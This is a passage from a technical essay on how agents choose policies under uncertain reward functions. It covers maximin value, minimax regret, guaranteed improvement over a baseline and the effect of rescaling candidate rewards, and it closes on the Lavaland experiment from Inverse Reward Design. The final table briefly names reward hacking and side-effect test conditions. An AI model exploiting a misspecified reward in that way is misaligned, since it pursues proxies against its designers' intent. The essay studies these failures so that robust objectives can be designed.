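The maximin column assumes data that narrow the range, but a district that follows maximin value enrols nobody and so never collects them. Its share stays at 0% unless another district tries the programme. The minimax-regret planner learns as a by-product of hedging. She doesn't experiment on one cohort to benefit the next, since each cohort gets the share that minimises the largest regret given what she knows at the time.

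The size of the split depends on how the planner measures welfare. If she uses the logarithm of mean completion, so that a fall matters more than an equal rise, the initial share is about 24.5% by Manski's formula for that case. The maximin choice doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the outcomes.

Dividing a population can guarantee a result that randomising one agent's choice achieves only on average. Manski illustrates the difference with a fatal disease, x-pox, for which exactly one of two treatments works and nobody knows which. A health agency that gives each treatment to half the population ensures that half survive, but a single patient takes one treatment and either lives or dies. An agent that acts once is in the patient's position and can keep its regret small only on average, whereas an agent that runs many copies of a task, or acts over many steps, is closer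 to the agency's position. Some people object to treating identical patients differently. Manski answers that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, but concedes that they are not treated equally afterwards.

With more options, the planner may not need to split. Manski's 2005 paper adds a third treatment that does exactly as well as the optimal split in every state, so giving it to everyone is also optimal. In *Social Planning under Uncertainty*, Manski (2023) credits the economist Jörg Stoye with the general finding that the allocation is not always split when there are more than two treatments.

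Data from a trial can also stop minimax regret from splitting the population. Suppose outcomes are either success or failure, welfare is the success rate, and a random sample of the population has tried the innovation. In his lecture on treatment choice, Manski reports that if any success rate is possible, minimax regret comes close to the simple rule of adopting the innovation if its success rate in the trial exceeds the known rate of the status quo. The maximin rule again never adopts it, whatever the trial finds. A theorem of Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin implies that any admissible rule here gives the innovation to everyone above some number of successes and to no one below it, so the planner can split the population at one number of successes at most. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' country example, by contrast, splitting returned when the gap between countries was large, because no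 amount of data from abroad could close it.

Even minimax regret does not always use evidence. Manski lists a case that Stoye found in which the rule ignores the trial data. The planner observes a continuous characteristic of each person, such as exact age, and assumes nothing about how the effects on similar people are related. Hardly anyone in a trial exactly matches a person outside it, so without such an assumption the trial gives her no information about that person.

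### Adding an option that the agent never takes

The best achievable return depends on which policies are available, so a new policy can change every other policy's regret. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954. Suppose the agent in the running example gets a fourth policy, D, which returns −20 under R1 and 12 under R2.

| Policy | Returns under R1, R2 | Worst regret without D | Worst regret with D |
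|---|---|---|---|
| N, do nothing | 0, 0 | 10 | 12 |
| A, act | 10, −1 | 1 | 13 |
| H, present practice | 3, −2 | 7 | 14 |
| D | −20, 12 | – | 30 |

D raises the best return under R2 from 0 to 12, which adds 12 to the regret of each of N, A and H under R2. The worst regret is now 13 for A and 12 for N, so an agent that must pick a single policy switches from acting to doing nothing. It doesn't pick D because D has a regret of 30 under R1.

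This looks irrational, because the availability of D is no evidence about which reward function is right, and A is still better than N by 10 under R1 and worse by 1 under R2. Yet the agent now chooses N. Decision theorists call this a failure of menu independence, the requirement that unchosen options should not affect the choice among the others. In an MDP the menu is the set of all policies, so adding one reckless action in one state may change what the agent does in other states. Maximin value avoids this particular reversal because its reference value is always zero.

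In this example, an agent that can randomise mixes A and D instead of choosing N. It minimises its worst regret, at about 9.07, by choosing A with probability 30/43 and D with probability 13/43. A does well where D does badly, and vice versa, so the mixture has an expected return of about 0.93 under R1 and 2.93 under R2, which is better than doing nothing under both. D is no longer irrelevant, since the agent sometimes chooses it. A maximin agent that can randomise would also mix A and D, in slightly different proportions.

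But randomising doesn't always answer Chernoff's objection. If D returned 1 under R2 instead of 12, the best mixture would leave D out, but the probability of A would still fall from 10/11 to 9/11. Savage describes a more extreme possibility, in which adding an act leads to an optimal mixture that includes neither the new act nor any act from the old mixture.

A defender of minimax regret can point out that a new policy changes the regrets only if it is better than every existing policy under some candidate reward function. Removing H from the table, or listing it ten times, would not affect the agent's choice. D matters because it lets the agent do far better than nothing under R2, and a measure of distance from the best achievable result ought to reflect that. This explains why the regrets rise, but not why the agent should now prefer N to A when the difference between them hasn't changed.

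Another reply is to reject the demand for consistency across menus. Manski argues in general terms that axioms about consistent behaviour describe a reasonable procedure but do not identify substantively good decisions, and he prefers to judge a rule by its consequences for the problem the planner faces. On that view, the agent with D available should look at its worst shortfall given D, whatever it would have chosen from another menu. The reply is stronger when nature fixes the menu than when a designer has drawn it up somewhat arbitrarily.

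Maximin value also violates a condition that most people find reasonable, which is that outcomes the agent's choice cannot affect should not change that choice. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether the agent's choice takes effect, and that on tails the agent gets −10 under R1 and 0 under R2 whatever it chose. Doing nothing then has expected returns of −5 and 0, and acting has 0 and −0.5. An agent that follows maximin value would do nothing without the coin but acts with it. For minimax regret, the coin halves every regret, so the agent acts in both cases. Averaging over a prior satisfies the condition and is also independent of the menu, but it needs the prior.

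Axiomatic work, including Stoye's, compares the criteria by the conditions that each meets, as John Milnor did in 1954 with axioms that Puppe and Schlag (2006) later re-examined. The comparison doesn't refute Chernoff, but it means that an agent without a prior can't escape his kind of complaint by switching to maximin value. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, Nordbrock (1974) tries to repair minimax regret by iterating it. He lists eight properties that a rational criterion should have and observes that none of the common criteria has all of them. The iterated form does, but only for decision problems that meet certain conditions, which his counterexamples show are necessary.

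## Guaranteed improvement over a baseline policy

Chernoff's complaint does not apply to an agent that compares every policy with one fixed baseline, such as present practice. Making D available raises the best achievable return under R2 but does not change the return of present practice, so A and N keep their scores relative to it. The coin toss that changed the maximin agent's choice makes no difference either, because the policy and the baseline get the same return on tails, which cancels out in the comparison. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and the agent's behaviour can depend heavily on that choice.

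Write $\pi_B$ for the baseline policy. The guaranteed improvement of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\zeta(\pi) = \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \big[\, V_R(\pi) - V_R(\pi_B) \,\big],$$

and the agent picks the policy with the largest $\zeta$, which cannot be negative if the agent is able to follow the baseline. Under every candidate, the chosen policy returns at least $\zeta$ more than the baseline, and its regret is at least $\zeta$ smaller.

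For $\zeta$ to be above 0, a single policy must beat the baseline under every candidate. If none does, the agent keeps the baseline or a policy that ties with it. This can make it more conservative than a maximin agent. In the earlier case where the maximin agent acts because doing nothing returns −8 under R1, acting returns 1 more than doing nothing under R1 but 6.9 less under R2, so an agent whose baseline is doing nothing does not act.

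If the baseline earns the same return under every candidate reward function, subtracting that return doesn't change how policies rank, so the agent makes the same choice as under maximin value. This happens with N in the running example, and whenever the baseline visits only state-action pairs with known rewards. Petrik and colleagues prove a similar result for uncertain transitions. If the designers know exactly where the baseline's own actions lead, the baseline has the same return in every model, and the problem becomes an ordinary worst-case problem that can be solved in polynomial time.

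### Comparing the two policies under the same candidate

When the baseline's return varies across candidate reward functions, the agent has to compare the two policies under one candidate at a time. Otherwise it would reject A because A earns −1 under R2 while present practice, H, earns 3 under R1, even though R1 and R2 can't both be right. H would also fail that mismatched comparison against itself, because its worst return, −2, is below its best, 3.

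Petrik and colleagues criticise earlier methods for this kind of separate comparison and show that it can reject a better policy. In their example, the only uncertainty lies in a state that the baseline and the optimal policy both pass through, and where they act the same way. The optimal policy returns 11 or −9, and the baseline 10 or −10. A separate comparison sets the optimal policy's worst return, −9, against the baseline's best, 10, so the baseline is kept. If the two policies are instead compared under the same outcome, the optimal policy is better by 1 in both cases.

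Separate comparison makes more sense when someone already knows the baseline's return. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) assumes this, arguing that a company usually has plenty of data about its present strategy. The paper orders four methods so that each needs more computation than the one before but is less likely to fall back on the baseline. The first subtracts a penalty from the reward of each poorly understood action. The second solves the full worst-case problem and finds a safe improvement whenever the first does. But knowing the baseline's return can also shrink the candidate set. If someone measured the return of present practice in the running example and got 3, R1 would be right and the agent should act.

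### Hedging between policies

An agent that may randomise can guarantee an expected gain of more than 1 over present practice. Suppose it chooses A with probability $q$ and N otherwise. Its expected gain over H is $7q - 3(1-q) = 10q - 3$ under R1 and $q + 2(1-q) = 2 - q$ under R2. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at $q = 5/11$, which guarantees a gain of 17/11, or about 1.55.

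The agent therefore acts less than half the time, compared with 10/11 under minimax regret. Its expected return is about 4.55 under R1 and −0.45 under R2. The mixture includes N because N improves on H by more than A does under R2, although it does worse than H under R1.

Sometimes randomising is the only way to guarantee any gain. Petrik and colleagues construct a problem with two possible models in which one action gains 1 over the baseline in the first model and 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of 1/2. They conclude that no constant factor can bound what an agent loses by using only deterministic policies.

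### A demonstrator as the baseline

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, applied the criterion to unknown rewards. Their agent watches an expert without knowing what the expert is being rewarded for. It knows a list of features of each state, such as speed or the absence of a collision, and assumes that the reward is a weighted average of them. The weights are unknown, so the candidate set contains every weighting whose weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. A policy's return is then the average, under the same weights, of its feature totals, which are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects. The agent estimates the expert's totals from recorded runs.

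An earlier algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng matched the expert's feature totals. That guarantees a return almost as good as the expert's, but also almost as bad. Syed and Schapire instead treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights, and the agent's payoff is its gain over the expert. Their algorithm keeps a weight on each feature and repeats two steps:

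1. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
2. Shift weight away from the features on which that policy does well relative to the expert and towards those on which it does badly.

For its final policy, the agent picks one of the policies from step 1 at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features $k$, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows as $k \ln k$.

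The expert might randomise, while the agent's mixtures contain only deterministic policies, so Syed and Schapire have to prove that the guaranteed gain isn't negative. They use von Neumann's minimax theorem, under which the game has the same value if the opponent chooses the weights first. Some deterministic policy is then optimal for those weights, so it does at least as well as the expert.

The swap also shows that the guaranteed gain equals the baseline's smallest regret over all mixtures of the candidates, because an opponent who moves first picks the weights for which the best policy beats the baseline by the least. In the running example, let R1 have weight $p$ and R2 have weight $1-p$. H's regret under the mixture is $2 - 5p$ when $p$ is at most 1/11 and $6p + 1$ when it is larger. The minimum is again 17/11, at $p = 1/11$. So a large guaranteed gain is a sign that the baseline is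 far from optimal under every mixture, and the gain is zero if the baseline is optimal under even one.

If the designers don't know whether a feature is good or bad, they can list both the feature and its negative. Syed and Schapire observe that doing this for every feature forces the guaranteed gain to zero, so the agent imitates the expert. The gain is zero because equal weights on each feature and its negative give a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes every baseline optimal. The agent can therefore guarantee an improvement only if the designers specify the sign of at least some features.

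They tested the algorithm on a toy simulator of a three-lane highway with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Matching the demonstrator | Maximising the guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 0.5 collisions per second |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8 off-roads per second | The same as the demonstrator | Medium speed, none of either |
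| None | – | – | Medium speed, none of either |

With no demonstrator, Syed and Schapire set the expert's feature totals to zero, which turns the criterion into maximin value. The agent trained on the malicious driver behaves just like that maximin agent, and drives much more safely than the one trained on the fast driver. The fast driver is already at top speed, and one candidate reward function puts all the weight on speed, so any slower policy would be worse than the baseline under that candidate. The agent therefore has to keep up the speed and accept the collisions it can't avoid. Its guaranteed gain is zero, and although it halved the collisions, the criterion didn't require it to.

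### Uncertain transitions

Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when the transitions are uncertain, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Even calculating the guaranteed gain of a single policy is NP-hard. In an ordinary worst-case problem of this kind, the imagined opponent can choose the most harmful transitions separately in each state. Here it has to choose one set of transitions that makes the new policy do badly and the baseline do well, although both policies may pass through the same states. Deciding whether a logical formula has a solution reduces to this problem.

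Uncertain rewards don't cause this problem if the transitions are known, because the visitation frequencies of both policies are fixed and the difference in return is linear in the reward function. If linear inequalities define the candidate set, a single linear program finds the best policy.

For uncertain transitions, Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that treats the transitions of the baseline's own actions as known exactly, then solve the resulting ordinary worst-case problem. The data often come from running the baseline, so its actions usually have the most data. The resulting policy follows the baseline in states where the model is poor and departs from it where the model is good, whereas earlier methods either adopted a new policy in every state or kept the old one.

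One experiment simulated customers using a website, with 36 states and 4 actions, and averaged the results over 40 runs. When data were scarce, the approximation improved on the baseline far more than the alternatives did, while a policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could do much worse than the baseline. A second experiment involved buying, storing and selling energy, and its baseline was the optimal policy for a simplified model with 3 price levels instead of 10. The approximation did best in most cases, but this comparison averaged only 5 runs.

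Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object that the approximation adds no caution if the baseline sometimes tries every action in every state, because the approximation then treats the whole model as known. They left the algorithm out of their benchmarks for this reason and because a safety test it relied on always failed in their experiments.

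### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Their own method uses the baseline as a constraint. It counts how often each action occurs in each state of the data. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. The remaining probability goes to whichever well-sampled action looks best in the estimated model. Suppose the baseline takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain too few examples of the third. The new policy also takes the third action with probability 0.2 and puts the other 0.8 on whichever of the first two looks better in the model.

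Laroche and colleagues tested it on a 5 × 5 grid where the agent moves as intended 75% of the time. The baseline scores 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets and measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%. Learning straight from the estimated model improved on the baseline on average but occasionally produced very bad policies, because the model was badly wrong about actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. The copying method almost never fell below the baseline, even in the worst runs.

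A maximin agent did worse than the naive one. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where it had the most data and so the least uncertainty, and ignored the goal. The agent in the running example also retreats to what it knows, but here that does worse than the baseline.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

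$$\frac{4B}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}} \;-\; G, \qquad L = \ln\frac{n\,m\,2^{\,n+1}}{\delta},$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of states and actions, $B$ bounds the size of any return, and $G$ is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. For the grid, with 25 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95, returns of at most 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, a threshold of 20 gives a permitted shortfall of more than 100. Thresholds of that size are the ones that work in the experiments, so the evidence for the method's safety in practice is almost entirely experimental. The best performer on the grid was in fact a variant without any guarantee, which may take a poorly sampled action less often than the baseline but never more often.

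Later work has mostly accepted the idea and tried to reduce what it requires. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, handle data generated by people whose policy is unknown. They estimate that policy from the data, prove a guarantee relative to the true one, and report little loss of performance. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce the amount of data needed for a guarantee by exploiting known structure in the environment, but *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes that amount as substantial.

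Other methods estimate the improvement itself. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learned policy abstain for some people, who then get the baseline decision, and adopts the result only if a lower confidence bound on the gain is positive. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses a similar rule for a language model that draws $N$ answers and keeps the best-scoring one. The model draws more than one answer only if, for some $N > 1$, the lower bound on the gain over a single draw is positive. The guarantee is asymptotic, and with limited data the rule may choose a smaller $N$ than would be best.

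These tests require confidence only in an average gain, so they can pass a policy that is worse than the baseline under a reward function that hasn't been ruled out. They suit uncertainty that more data can reduce. If two reward functions fit all the evidence equally well, a larger sample doesn't help, and the policy has to be compared with the baseline under both.

### Relative pessimism

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) builds the paired comparison into the training of neural networks. The learner has only a fixed log of past behaviour, and the baseline is the policy that produced the log. A second network, the critic, estimates how good each action is in each state. It is trained to make the learner's policy look as bad as possible relative to the logged behaviour, with a penalty for estimates that contradict the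 log. The learner then improves its policy according to those estimates. A smaller penalty coefficient $\beta$ makes the critic more pessimistic.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned policy is at least as good as the logged one for any $\beta \ge 0$. The critic can choose the true values, which carry no penalty, so its most pessimistic estimate of the gain never exceeds the true gain. If the learner copies the logged behaviour, the estimated gain is zero whatever values the critic chooses. The learned policy therefore has an estimated gain of at least zero, and its true gain is at least as large. With $\beta = 0$, the rewards have no effect on the critic, and the learner imitates the logged behaviour.

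A critic that is pessimistic about the learner's return, rather than its gain over the baseline, guarantees an improvement only if $\beta$ is chosen well. Cheng and colleagues call this absolute pessimism. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) includes a one-step example in which pessimism about returns and minimising regret also lead to different choices.

The experiments used standard simulated robots. In the clearest case, relative pessimism beat the logged behaviour for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. On a log of mixed medium and expert running by a simulated cheetah, the logged behaviour scored 64.3, relative pessimism 94.8 and absolute pessimism 39.7. These scores are medians over ten runs, with $\beta$ chosen separately for each method and dataset by testing the policies. Absolute pessimism did better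 in a few cases, including one hopping task where it scored 94.8 and relative pessimism 85.6.

Neither method improved on the logs of human demonstrations. In a pen-turning task the humans scored 207.8 and relative pessimism scored 53.1, and in a task of moving an object they scored 86.1 and 0.1. None of the other methods that Cheng and colleagues compared did better than the humans. They suspect that the learner's class of policies didn't contain the behaviour in the logs. The guarantee requires the baseline to be among the available policies, so it doesn't apply to a learner that can't reproduce its baseline.

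### Which baseline?

In the running example, changing only the baseline changes both the guaranteed gain and the chosen policy. The last two rows add two poor policies that serve only as baselines.

| Baseline | Its returns under R1, R2 | Agent's choice | Guaranteed gain | Returns of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, do nothing | 0, 0 | N | 0 | 0, 0 |
| H, present practice | 3, −2 | A with probability 5/11, otherwise N | 1.55 | 4.55, −0.45 |
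| A, act | 10, −1 | A | 0 | 10, −1 |
| Bad under both | −20, −20 | N | 20 | 0, 0 |
| Bad under R2 only | 0, −20 | A | 10 | 10, −1 |

The size of the gain is a poor measure of the quality of the choice. The gain is largest, at 20, when the baseline is doing nothing, and it is zero when the baseline is A, because A is already a good policy. But a baseline of A raises the floor, since the agent rejects any policy that returns less than 10 under R1.

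A baseline that is bad under only one candidate is more dangerous. Other policies improve on it so much under that candidate that the candidate hardly affects the choice. With the baseline in the last row, the agent would still act with certainty if acting lost 10 under R2 instead of 1. With that larger loss, minimax regret would have the agent act half the time, and maximin value would have it never act. Acting would guarantee a gain of 10 over the baseline, but under R2 the agent would lose 10 compared with doing nothing.

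Laroche and colleagues measured the effect of baseline quality on random MDPs with 50 states. When the baseline was close to random, it was easy to beat, and learning directly from the estimated model did best on both the average and the worst runs. Copying the baseline was too cautious when data were scarce. When the baseline was near the optimum, only the methods that copy it stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs, though they lost a little. So copying is most useful when the baseline is already good.

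Doing nothing is an attractive baseline when it is harmless under every candidate, but it makes the agent as reluctant to act as maximin value does. It is a poor baseline for a car already on a motorway, where almost any driving is better than letting go of the wheel. Current practice has the advantage that people know it and have usually lived with its consequences. If the baseline is a demonstrator's policy, the demonstrator may know the right reward function, in which case the demonstrations are also evidence about which candidates to keep.

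Research on side effects, meaning harm to things that the reward function leaves out, often uses a moving baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current step on. If the agent were instead penalised for every departure from a world in which it never acted, it would have a reason to undo its cure of a patient who would have died without it. *Deep SPI* (2025) also moves its reference point, though for a different purpose, by keeping each new policy close to the previous one during training.

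With a moving baseline, however, an agent can judge every step an improvement and still end up worse off than if it had done nothing. Suppose that preparing for a task gives a reward of −5 under R1 and 0 under R2. Afterwards the agent can do X, which gives 10 under R1 and 1 under R2, do Y, which gives 2 under both, or stop and get 0. At the start, preparing and then doing X beats doing nothing by 5 under R1 and by 1 under R2, so the agent prepares. Once it has prepared, the −5 applies whether it continues or stops, so it drops out of the comparison. Y now guarantees a gain of 2 over stopping and X only 1, so the agent switches to Y. Its total under R1 is −3, compared with 0 if it had never started. An agent that kept inaction from the start as its baseline would still count the −5 and would go on to do X.

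## What happens when candidate reward functions are shifted or rescaled

If an MDP never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes no preference between policies, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. When a candidate $R$ becomes $aR + b$ with $a > 0$, the return of every policy becomes

$$V_{aR+b}(\pi) = a\,V_R(\pi) + \frac{b}{1-\gamma},$$

so the policies keep their order. (If a task can end early, the constant does matter, because a bonus of 0.5 per step is a reason to keep going.) An expert who knew the right reward function would behave identically under both versions, so nobody could tell them apart by watching her.

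The worst-case criteria compare returns under different candidate reward functions, so shifting or rescaling one of the candidates can change what the agent does.

### Adding 5 to one candidate

Adding 0.5 per step to R2 in the running example adds 5 to every return under R2 when the discount factor is 0.9.

| Policy | Returns under R1 and shifted R2 | Worst return | Worst regret | Worst gain over H |
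|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, do nothing | 0, 5 | 0 | 10 | −3 |
| A, act | 10, 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| H, present practice | 3, 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

A maximin agent that has to pick a single policy did nothing before the change and now acts. The regrets and the gains over H are unchanged, because the 5 cancels when the agent subtracts one return under R2 from another.

If the agent can randomise and the shift is $b$, choosing A with probability $q$ returns $10q$ under R1 and $b - q$ under R2. For $b$ between 0 and 11, the worst case is best at $q = b/11$. With $b = 5$ the agent acts with probability 5/11, which is also what it does when it maximises the guaranteed improvement over H. The two agree because subtracting H's returns, 3 and −2, raises R2 by 5 relative to R1. Every reference value works as a shift in this way:

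| What the agent subtracts | Amounts under R1, R2 | Shift of R2 relative to R1 | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (maximin value) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The worst policy's return | 0, −2 | 2 | 2/11 |
| H's return | 3, −2 | 5 | 5/11 |
| The best policy's return (minimax regret) | 10, 0 | 10 | 10/11 |
| A's return | 10, −1 | 11 | 1 |

Subtracting the worst policy's return gives a little-studied criterion called maximin joy. Puppe and Schlag (2006) analyse it alongside the other two in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Designers who use maximin value also pick a row of the table, knowingly or not, when they decide what a reward of 0 stands for under each candidate.

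A large enough shift removes the caution altogether. Adding 13 to R2 makes every return under R2 higher than every return under R1, so the maximin agent behaves as if it were certain of R1. Subtracting 13 makes it behave as if it were certain of R2. Puppe and Schlag study this situation for a firm whose profits in a recession are always lower than in a boom. Suppose one act returns 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, while another returns 1 and 10. Maximin value favours the second act because it returns 1 more in the recession, and no outcome in the boom can affect the choice.

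A shift sometimes carries real information. If every candidate measures the same thing in the same unit, such as money, then higher returns under R2 mean that people are better off if R2 is right, and a cautious designer has reason to worry more about R1. Uncertainty about transitions is often like this, since one reward function scores all the possible worlds. Reward uncertainty usually isn't, because the candidates score the same world and assign it different values. Learned reward models have a related problem, since comparisons between answers to the same prompt leave an additive constant undetermined for each prompt.

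### Multiplying one candidate by 20

Shifting a candidate reward function by a constant doesn't change which policy minimax regret or guaranteed improvement selects, but rescaling one candidate can. If someone multiplies R2 by 20, N still returns 0 under both candidates, A returns 10 and −20, and H returns 3 and −40. The worst regret is now 10 for N and 20 for A, so a minimax-regret agent that must pick a single policy switches from acting to doing nothing. If it can randomise, it solves $10(1-q) = 20q$ and acts with probability $q = 1/3$.

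| Criterion, with randomising allowed | Probability of acting before | After multiplying R2 by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin value | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 10/11 | 1/3 |
| Improvement over H | 5/11 | 1 |
| Average with equal weights | 1 | 0 |

The same change makes the regret agent more reluctant to act and the agent with H as its baseline more willing. Under R2, A's loss compared with N grows from 1 to 20, which raises the regret of acting. But A and N both beat H under R2, and multiplying by 20 enlarges those gains, so the guaranteed improvement over H now depends only on R1, under which acting is best.

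The maximin choice does not change here, but only because N's return under R2 is 0, which stays 0 when multiplied. In the earlier case, doing nothing returned −8 under R1 and 0 under R2, while acting returned −7 and −6.9, so a maximin agent acted. Doubling R2 turns −6.9 into −13.8, which is worse than −8, so the agent does nothing.

Averaging has the same problem. With the original numbers, the agent acts if R1 has a probability above 1/11, but after the rescaling it acts only if that probability is above 2/3. Multiplying one candidate's rewards by twenty has the same effect on the agent's choice as making that candidate twenty times as likely relative to the other, so a designer who uses averaging has to specify the candidates' units as well as their probabilities.

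### Putting the candidates on a common scale

One remedy is to normalise each candidate before comparing them. Normalising by range means subtracting the worst policy's return and dividing by the gap between the best and the worst, so that returns under every candidate run from 0 to 1. In the running example, N, A and H then return 0, 1 and 0.3 under R1, and 1, 0.5 and 0 under R2. Adding 5 to R2 or multiplying it by 20 doesn't change these numbers.

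The best return is now 1 under every candidate, so a policy's regret is 1 minus its return, and maximin value and minimax regret always give the same policies. Here, both give the policy that acts with probability 2/3.

But the range depends on the worst available policy, even if no sensible agent would choose it. If H were removed, the probability of acting would fall to 1/2. If H returned −20 under R2 instead of −2, A's loss of 1 would be a small fraction of the range, and the agent would act with probability 20/21. Raw regret doesn't have this problem, because H doesn't affect the best return. In a realistic MDP, the worst policy probably does as much damage as possible, and the size of that damage is an odd standard for judging small mistakes.

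Normalising by range also treats all candidate reward functions as having equal stakes, even when the choice of policy matters enormously under one and barely at all under another.

With only two policies, no normalisation that uses the returns alone can help. Suppose A is better under R1 and N is better under R2. Shifting and rescaling each candidate separately can turn A's returns under R1 and R2 into 1 and 0, and N's into 0 and 1. This is true whether A gains 10 over N under R1 and loses 1 under R2, or gains 1 and loses 10. A rule that ignored both the zero and the unit of each candidate would have to treat these cases alike, so it couldn't take the sizes of gains and losses into account.

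Another method divides each return by the best return under the same candidate. Computer scientists call this the competitive ratio and use it to judge online algorithms, which must decide before seeing all their input. Dividing removes the unit, but it requires a meaningful zero and positive best returns. In the running example, the best return under R2 is 0, so the ratio is undefined there. Adding 5 to R2 makes the agent act with probability 5/6, and adding 50 raises that probability to about 0.98.

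Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, describe an agent's behaviour by the action it takes for every set of states it might consider possible. They prove that if some assignment of values explains this behaviour as maximin, then another assignment explains it as minimax regret, and another as maximising the competitive ratio. The agent's choices alone therefore can't show which criterion it follows. The criteria meaningfully disagree only when something other than those choices has fixed the values.

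The best source of such numbers is probably a pair of outcomes on which all the candidates agree. If the designers are sure that an idle robot is worth 0 and a wrecked robot −100 under every candidate, those two values fix the zero and the unit, so the returns are comparable without normalisation. This assumes that the difference between the two outcomes matters equally under every candidate, which seems reasonable when the candidates are guesses about one person's wishes but less so when they represent different people.

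Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask how someone should act if she is unsure which moral theory is right. A theory that counts only welfare and a theory that forbids lying may each rank her options clearly, but neither provides an exchange rate between a lie and a lost year of life. Proposals include giving every theory the same range over the available options, or the same variance. Both have the difficulties described above, since they depend on which options are available and rule out one theory having more at stake than another. This literature mostly weights theories by their probabilities, so adding a constant to one theory's values doesn't affect the choice, and the debate is about how to set the units.

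### A robot that plans for the worst reward function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the zero-point problem while building their lava-avoiding robot. The robot treats the reward function that its designer wrote as evidence about the one she intended. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features of the path, and that a designer whose true weights are $w^*$ writes down weights $\tilde w$ with probability

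$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the feature total that a robot following $\tilde w$ would be expected to collect in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true weights. Since training contained no lava, this distribution includes reward functions that punish lava heavily.

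The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward function that the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of these reward functions, and the other treats the designer's reward function as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour in training.

The robot's candidate reward functions are sampled from the distribution, and it can take the worst case over the whole path or at each step. Suppose a path crosses two cells, and one sampled reward function gives them +1 and −1 while another gives them −1 and +1. The worst total for the whole path is 0, but adding up the worst value in each cell gives −2. The step-by-step version is more cautious, and it was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. This is suspected to be a side effect of sampling. The whole-path version needs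 a single sampled reward function that penalizes every dangerous kind of terrain, whereas the step-by-step version only needs each kind to be penalized by at least one sampled function.

They prove that shifting all the features by a constant in the training environment leaves the distribution over weights unchanged. Shifting the features can change a worst-case plan, however, because it adds a different constant to each reward function, depending on its weights. Measuring height from the starting point instead of from sea level is one such shift. In their example, a robot chooses between two actions, and someone recodes the features so that one action has the value 0 for every feature. That action then scores 0 under every reward function, and the robot takes it unless the other action is better under all of them. In the running example, a maximin agent does nothing if N is coded as zero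 and acts if A is coded as zero.

Adding a constant to one candidate reward function can change which path has the best worst case, so "Inverse Reward Design" proposes three reference values to subtract from a path's reward under each candidate. The first is the reward of the initial state, which represents doing nothing. The second is the reward of the average features in training, which represents familiar behaviour. The third is the smoothed best return, $\log \int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, taken over all paths $\xi$. With this third value subtracted, a path's score is the logarithm of the probability that someone who pursued $w$ imperfectly would take it, so the robot looks for a path that would be fairly likely under every sampled reward function.

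None of the options removes the effect of units. If one sampled reward function has weights twenty times as large as another's, it will tend to dominate the worst case. The evidence alone can't determine the unit, because $w^*$ and $\beta$ appear in the formula only as a product, so a designer with larger weights is indistinguishable from a more careful one.

The main experiment, called Lavaland, took place on a grid with dirt, grass, target cells and lava. The true objective was to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass and avoiding lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered a lava cell, in four conditions:

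| Condition | What the robot perceives | What goes wrong in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The designer never considered lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training | Lava looks like a target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
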